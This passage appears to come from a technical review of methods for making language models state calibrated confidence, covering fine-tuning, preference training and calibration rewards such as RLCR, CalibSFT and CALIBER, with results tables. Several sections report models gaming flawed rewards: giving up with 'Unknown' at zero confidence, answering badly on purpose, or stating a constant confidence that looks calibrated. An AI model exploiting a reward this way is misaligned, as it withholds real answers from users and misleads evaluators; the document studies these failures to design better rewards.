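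Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to state their confidence. They built each training target from the model's own answers. Suppose the question is what causes the colours in a soap bubble, and eight of ten sampled answers are E, interference. The consistency is 0.8, but answers with that consistency are often wrong. So they looked up how often the most frequent answer was right among all questions with the same consistency, which is 35% in their illustration for MMLU-Pro. They then added a random number between −0.05 and 0.05 so that the model wouldn't learn just a few fixed values. The target might read "The answer is E and my confidence score is 0.37."

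The training set had 2,000 questions each from MMLU-Pro and GSM8K and 800 from TriviaQA. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on all three. The last three rows cover subjects that did not appear in the training set.

| Test questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 30% | 33% | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
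| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 21% | 20% | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 49% | 48% | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 81% | 78% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 69% | 68% | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58% | 62% | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Accuracy hardly changed, because the target answer was the model's own most frequent answer, whether or not it was correct. Calibration therefore improved through changes in the stated confidence, unlike most of the gain from REHEARSE. Discrimination improved on all six sets, which a general drop in confidence can't explain.

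The two improvements had different sources. When Steyvers and colleagues used the raw consistency as the target, AUC was about the same, but ECE on MMLU-Pro was 0.31 instead of 0.05. A model can learn which of its answers are unreliable just from how much its own answers disagree, but it needs questions with known answers to learn how often the unreliable ones are wrong.

The large results on the training subjects partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. They removed many questions on which all ten answers agreed, and such questions tend to be easy. GPT-4.1-mini's most frequent answer was right on 54% of the full MMLU-Pro set but only 31% of the test questions. A harder set makes an overconfident model look worse, and a trained model can do well on it partly by learning that its questions are usually hard.

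The same selection may explain why calibration got worse on TruthfulQA, where ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.18 in GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.08 to 0.18 in Llama. Both models get about 80% of these questions right, so a model trained mostly on questions it fails could easily have become underconfident there, although ECE doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. Llama's ECE fell from 0.27 to 0.09 on medicine and from 0.34 to 0.08 on law, a larger improvement than GPT-4.1-mini's.

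Variety in the training questions also helped. When GPT-4.1-mini trained on trivia alone, its ECE on arithmetic fell only to 0.38, and its accuracy there dropped from 21% to 6%.

### From rating one answer to comparing two questions

A model that can rate its confidence in single answers should also be able to pick which of two questions it is more likely to get right. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by showing models pairs of questions and checking whether they picked the one with higher consistency. They also trained models on these comparisons, with or without the ratings. The table shows average results for GPT-4.1-mini across the three new subjects.

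| Training | ECE of ratings | AUC of ratings | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.65 | 60% |
| Ratings | 0.19 | 0.70 | 58% |
| Comparisons | 0.22 | 0.63 | 67% |
| Both | 0.14 | 0.74 | 73% |

Neither skill carried over to the other. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines rather than a single sense of its own uncertainty. The order of the steps may also matter. In the rating task, the model states its confidence after answering, but in the comparison task it chooses between two questions before answering either, so it can't use its answers to decide.

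Training on both tasks gave the best results on both, but it also used more examples, which may account for some of the gain. In Llama, the combined training improved the ratings on new subjects but lowered correct comparisons from 69% to 66%, compared with training on comparisons alone. A developer who wants a model to rate its answers, rank questions and decline the ones it can't answer should probably train and test each skill separately.

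### Cost, reach and requirements

No experiment has compared the two remedies on the same model and questions. Their ECE figures are not comparable because Steyvers and colleagues chose harder questions and required answers without written reasoning, which is why accuracy on school arithmetic was so low. A fair comparison would give GPT-4.1-mini the game record on the same test sets, with and without reasoning.

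REHEARSE works with any model that accepts a long prompt, including commercial ones whose weights are secret. It needs 50 questions with known answers, although Fang and colleagues describe it as needing no labelled data. The game itself takes little computing, but every later question has to include a record of 1,500 to 3,000 tokens, and the model has to write out its reasoning, so each question takes three or four times as much computing as a plain one. The correction disappears if someone leaves the record out.

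Fine-tuning reverses this pattern. It needs access to the weights or to a company's fine-tuning service, thousands of questions with known answers, and ten sampled answers to each. For GPT-4.1-mini, the full question sets contained about 25,700 questions, or roughly 257,000 short answers. After training, the model gives its confidence along with a single answer, with no extra text in the prompt. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also proposes supervised training as a first stage before training by reward.

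The game record gives steadier results on new subjects, but it makes the models only a few points more cautious. Fine-tuning was more useful because it made the models' confidence a better guide to which answers were wrong, even in medicine and law. It also carries a larger risk of overcorrection when the new questions are easier than the training questions.

A trained correction may not survive further training either. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested how ordinary fine-tuning for new tasks affects confidence scores based on a model's probabilities or on the agreement among its answers. Calibration got worse in 112 of 216 set-ups and better in 104. The paper did not test stated confidence, but a developer who adapts a calibrated model to a new task would be wise to measure its calibration again.

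## Overconfidence: preference training and rewards for honest confidence

Supervised fine-tuning needs a target confidence for every answer, whereas preference training and reinforcement learning need only a way to score the model's answers. Training creates overconfidence if the score favours confident answers, but can reduce it if the score compares stated confidence with whether the answer was correct. Part of this improvement carries over to subjects the model did not train on, but the trained models remain overconfident on hard, unfamiliar questions. Some look well calibrated only because they state nearly the same confidence every time.

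### Reward models that favour confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether the reward models used in RLHF give higher scores to confident answers regardless of their quality. They took pairs of answers, one better than the other, and added a line to each answer stating its confidence from 0 to 10. In one test, they compared two copies of the same answer, one with a random confidence from 7 to 10 and the other with a random confidence from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when the answer was the worse one of its pair. A language model trained on such rewards is therefore rewarded for stating high confidence, whether or not it is right.

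As expected, two models gave a fairly wide range of confidence scores on common-sense questions before preference training and almost only high ones afterwards. One was trained with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and the other with DPO.

Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections, neither of which needs questions with known answers. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on the copies. It learns to prefer high confidence on the better answer of each pair and low confidence on the worse one. The second, PPO-C, keeps the reward model but removes the confidence statement before scoring the answer. It then adjusts the score:

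$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})\,(p - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the reward for the answer alone, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of such rewards, and $p$ is the stated confidence. If the average is 2 and an answer earns 3, stating 90% confidence raises the reward to 3.8 and stating 20% lowers it to 2.4. If the answer earns only 1, stating 90% lowers the reward to 0.2 and stating 20% raises it to 1.6.

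This rule has the same flaw as penalizing the absolute difference between confidence and outcome. The reward is linear in $p$, so the best choice is always 0% or 100%. The rule also treats an answer as good if the reward model scores it highly, even if the answer is wrong.

The table gives averages over six sets of questions, which the models answered without written reasoning. The last three rows show the results of applying the idea behind PPO-M to DPO.

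| Model and training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, before preference training | 51% | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Llama3-8B, ordinary PPO | 54% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Llama3-8B, PPO-M | 54% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Llama3-8B, PPO-C | 54% | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Mistral-7B, ordinary DPO | 56% | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO with extra data | 56% | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO with confidence pairs | 56% | 0.26 | 0.61 |

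Llama's average ECE fell slightly after ordinary PPO in these results because its accuracy improved, although Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse. Adding accuracy and ECE gives a rough estimate of Llama's average confidence, which was 95% after ordinary PPO, 92% after PPO-M and 87% after PPO-C. PPO-M and PPO-C somewhat lowered the model's confidence in all its answers but did not help it distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

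The DPO version improved discrimination, but about half of its reduction in ECE also appeared when the model trained on the same extra answers without confidence scores. On SciQ, a set of science questions the model gets about 89% right, training on the confidence pairs raised ECE from 0.08 to 0.10, which may be an overcorrection.

### Preferences from a listener

People also judge a model's confidence from its tone and the details it adds. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) built preference pairs that take this into account. A "speaker" model answered each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times. A program removed the answer from each response, and a "listener" model decided from the remaining text whether to accept the answer. For example, the listener may accept a response that says the speaker remembers seeing the film in the cinema, without knowing which film the speaker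 named.

Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected tied for the highest rank. Right answers that it rejected came next, and wrong answers that it accepted came last. DPO then trained the speaker on about 14,000 pairs ranked this way.

Five annotators played a trivia game with a "teammate" whose answers came from either the original Mistral-7B or the trained version. Excluding questions whose answers the annotators already knew, they accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one, out of just under 80 answers from each. The number of right answers they accepted hardly changed, from 31 to 30. The trained model hedged more when it was wrong, but it could be rude when it was right. For example, it added "Duh" after answering with 100% confidence that the attack on Pearl Harbor took place in December.

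Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested the model on TruthfulQA, whose questions about common misconceptions were not in the training set. The share of truthful answers rose from 27% to 55%, compared with 39% when the model was trained only to prefer right answers to wrong ones. The share of informative answers fell from 99% to 90%. The model can avoid a false statement by saying "I don't know", but the 9-point fall in informative answers suggests that this explains only about a third of the gain. The model therefore made fewer false claims on new questions, but the test didn't measure whether its confidence matched its accuracy.

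The ranking puts a wrong answer that sounds unsure as high as a right answer that sounds sure, and higher than a right answer that sounds unsure, so a model could do well by giving wrong answers and sounding unsure about them. The trained models' accuracy on the questions they answered stayed about the same, but later methods that rewarded only calibration ran into this problem.

### The reward for a 60% chance

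Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined accuracy and calibration in a single reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning models gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess costs nothing under this rule, and neither does false certainty. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence $p$ after its answer and subtracts the Brier penalty:

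$$R = z - (p - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model outputs a confidence of 0.6, the reward is $1 - 0.16 = 0.84$ for a right answer and $-0.36$ for a wrong one, so the average reward is $0.6 \times 0.84 - 0.4 \times 0.36 = 0.36$. If it outputs a confidence of 1.0, the reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the average is 0.20.

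For an answer with probability $q$ of being right, the average reward is

$$q - (p-q)^2 - q(1-q) = q^2 - (p-q)^2.$$

The second term is smallest when the model states its true chance of being right, so the reward favors honest confidence. With an honest $p$, only $q^2$ remains, which grows with $q$, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. The Brier penalty alone lacks this second property. Under that penalty, giving the 60% answer with honest confidence would score −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would score a perfect 0. Under RLCR, the deliberately wrong answer still scores 0, but the honest attempt scores 0.36 on average.

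Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked information it needed. In a separate experiment, they trained the model on mathematics. The table compares each trained model's results on the kind of question it was trained on with its average over other question sets, six for the HotpotQA model and five for the mathematics model.

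| Training | Accuracy, training subject | ECE, training subject | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, ordinary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, ordinary | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

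After ordinary training on HotpotQA, accuracy and ECE add up to 100% on both the training subject and the others, which means the model's stated confidence was close to 100% for almost every answer. Its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. RLCR raised the AUC to 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other subjects, with little or no loss of accuracy.

The calibration transferred only partly to other subjects, where ECE was about half its starting value but seven times as high as on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues also collected several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each different answer. Only one of them can be right, so a total above 100% means the model is overconfident. The total stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on new subjects.

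RLCR also instructs the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Damani and colleagues separated the effect of this instruction from that of the reward, so prompting can be compared directly with training.

| Training and prompt | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary, with uncertainty analysis | 0.34 | 0.39 |
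| RLCR, without uncertainty analysis | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR, with uncertainty analysis | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The instruction helped both models, but much less than the reward did. The comparison slightly favours RLCR because only the RLCR model was trained to write these analyses. But even without the analysis, the RLCR model was far better calibrated than the ordinary model with it, and on HotpotQA it wrote about half as much text.

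### Rewards that teach a model to give up

Changing the formula slightly can bring back the incentive to answer badly on purpose. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which combinations of rewards avoid this and reports results from training small models with both safe and unsafe ones. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on another version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, where $p$ is again the stated confidence.

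| Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | $0$ | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| $1-(1-p)^2$ | $-p^2$ | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| $1-2(1-p)^2$ | $-2p^2$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| $1+\ln p$ | $\ln(1-p)$ | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| $-(1-p)^2$ | $-p^2$ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

RLCR, in the second row, kept its accuracy. The third row doubles the Brier penalty, so a model that honestly reports a probability $q$ of being right gets an average reward of $q(2q-1)$. This is negative when $q$ is below 50%, so the model does better by giving a wrong answer at 0% confidence, which gets a reward of 0. With the logarithmic score in the fourth row, the same is true when $q$ is below about 65%. Some of the trained models did answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The last row has no reward for being right, and the model stopped giving correct answers altogether.

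A person who looked only at calibration would miss this failure, because a model that gives up and says so is perfectly calibrated.

The proofs show which behaviour earns the most reward, but training may not find it. On one set of mathematics problems, the model kept trying under the doubled penalty, even on hard problems that it solved only about a third of the time. On another set, a reward that is safe in theory cut accuracy on the easy problems from 53% to 33%.

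Safe rewards all give the highest average reward for honest confidence, but some penalize slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, and others do the reverse. In most of the experiments, the models erred in the direction their reward penalized less. A developer could use this to favour caution where overconfidence is harmful, but the main comparisons tested each model on the same kinds of questions it had trained on, so they don't show whether the effect carries over to new kinds of questions.

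### Confidence levels a model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* examines how this affects a model that always states high confidence. Before any calibration training, three recent open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers to mathematics problems, even though many of the answers were wrong.

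The paper treats each confidence level as an option that the model picks with some probability. Training changes the model's tendency to pick level $i$ in proportion to

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar{u}),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the current probability of picking that level, $u_i$ is its average reward and $\bar{u}$ is the average over all levels. Suppose that an answer has a 30% chance of being right and that the model says 95% in 99 cases out of 100 and 30% in the other. The honest level earns far more under the Brier penalty, −0.21 against −0.63, but it is so rare that the formula gives a push of only 0.004. If the model used the two levels equally often, the push would be about 0.11, some 25 times as strong.

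Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered ECE but did not improve discrimination. The model had mostly moved from one narrow set of confidence levels to another. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and the target confidence for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%, so the average target still equals the 40% success rate. The training set contains equally many examples of each target level, so the model practises the whole range. The model learns to state its confidence from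 all answers but learns the reasoning only from correct ones.

The table shows average results after training on mathematics. The other subjects include trivia, reading comprehension and logic puzzles.

| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE | AUC | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 45.4% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.14 | 0.80 | 46.4% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
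| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 44.0% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 45.7% | 0.18 | 0.71 |

On the other subjects, supervised training alone lowered ECE but made the model worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Reinforcement learning improved discrimination, and combining the two gave the best results on both measures. Starting from CalibSFT also improved average calibration and discrimination for four other reward-based methods.

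A supervised first stage worked less well for Damani and colleagues. It improved the calibration of their mathematics model, but accuracy on other subjects dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%. Their model learned to imitate analyses of uncertainty written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1. CalibSFT uses only the model's own text, which may be why it caused no such drop. Consistency training also worked better when the target answers came from the model itself.

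### New subjects, and the same confidence for everything

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) has models state their confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. The first estimate can reflect only how hard the question looks, so the reward compares it with the model's success rate over several attempts. The second is about a particular answer, so the reward depends on whether that answer is correct. Models are also still rewarded for correct answers.

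Finlay and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, then tested both on GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (short questions about obscure facts). The table gives the ECE of the second confidence statement, along with results for simplified versions of the other methods under the same conditions.

| Test | Ordinary, 7B | RLCR, 7B | CALIBER, 7B | Ordinary, 30B | RLCR, 30B | CALIBER, 30B |
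|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| TriviaQA | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| SimpleQA | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Both calibration methods beat ordinary training everywhere, but they still left the models far too confident on SimpleQA. The models got only about 5% of its questions right. The smaller CALIBER model's ECE of 0.30 implies that its average stated confidence was about 35%, and the larger model's was about 45%.

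A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence carries no information about which answers are right. On GPQA, the smaller CALIBER model got 38% of the questions right and had an ECE of only 0.09, but its Brier score was 0.246, worse than the 0.236 it would have scored by stating 38% confidence for every question. Its AUC was 0.585, so its confidence was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

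CoCA-lite, a simplified method in which the model states its confidence only before reasoning, is a more extreme case. In the 30-billion-parameter model, it reached an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics, almost as good as CALIBER's 0.022. But its AUC was 0.508, close to chance, and its Brier score of 0.143 was about what the model would get by stating 83%, its average accuracy, for every answer. The problem is visible in the results on new subjects. The table estimates each model's average confidence from its accuracy and ECE.

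| Test | CoCA-lite, accuracy | CoCA-lite, confidence | CoCA-lite, AUC | CALIBER, accuracy | CALIBER, confidence | CALIBER, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83% | 80–85% | 0.51 | 82% | 80–84% | 0.80 |
| GPQA | 61% | 80% | 0.57 | 58% | 61% | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 62% | 80% | 0.50 | 57% | 68% | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 81% | 0.49 | 5% | 45% | 0.67 |

CoCA-lite apparently taught the model to report about 80% confidence whatever the question. That happened to match its accuracy on the mathematics problems, so the error showed up only on harder questions. A developer who checked only ECE on the training subject would have deployed a model that is 80% sure of answers that are almost always wrong.

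Finlay and colleagues describe how such a collapse can happen. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces the better ones. All the attempts share the same target for the first confidence statement, so if the model states similar confidence each time, the rewards for that statement are nearly equal. The reward for being right varies much more and outweighs these small differences. In CALIBER, they avoided this by training only the first statement for a while before adding the other rewards. CalibSFT addresses a related problem. In both cases, the model doesn't try enough different confidence levels to learn which are better.

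They also tested whether the two targets matter by swapping them. The swapped version had a higher ECE on all three new subjects at both sizes, with the clearest gaps in the larger model. But the two versions of the larger model also had different training schedules, with 100 steps in the first stage for CALIBER and 400 for the swapped version. The smaller model's results are better evidence because its schedules matched. Its swapped version had an ECE 0.03 to 0.05 higher on GPQA and TriviaQA and 0.23 higher on SimpleQA.

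### Anchoring and framing

No experiment appears to have tested preference training against anchoring or framing, so the evidence on it concerns confidence. Huang and colleagues tried six remedies for anchoring, but none used preference training. The closest tests used DPO and rate matching against misleading cues, such as a user's suggested answer.

Anchoring would be fairly easy to treat with a reward, because an estimate can be scored against the true value. In the earlier formula for an anchored estimate, $m + s\,(a-m)$, the squared error against a true value $t$ is $(m - t + s(a-m))^2$. With anchors placed equally far above and below the model's own estimate $m$, this averages

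$$(m-t)^2 + s^2(a-m)^2,$$

which is smallest when the anchor's pull $s$ is 0. A reward for accuracy alone would then discourage anchoring, as long as the anchors in training really are uninformative.

Framing is harder to correct with rewards, since advice about a risky investment or a medical treatment often has no correct answer to reward. Human ratings would be a poor substitute, because the same wording may sway the raters. A reward could instead penalise any difference between the model's answers to the gain and loss versions of a question, but it would also need to penalise the model for ignoring a real change in the odds.
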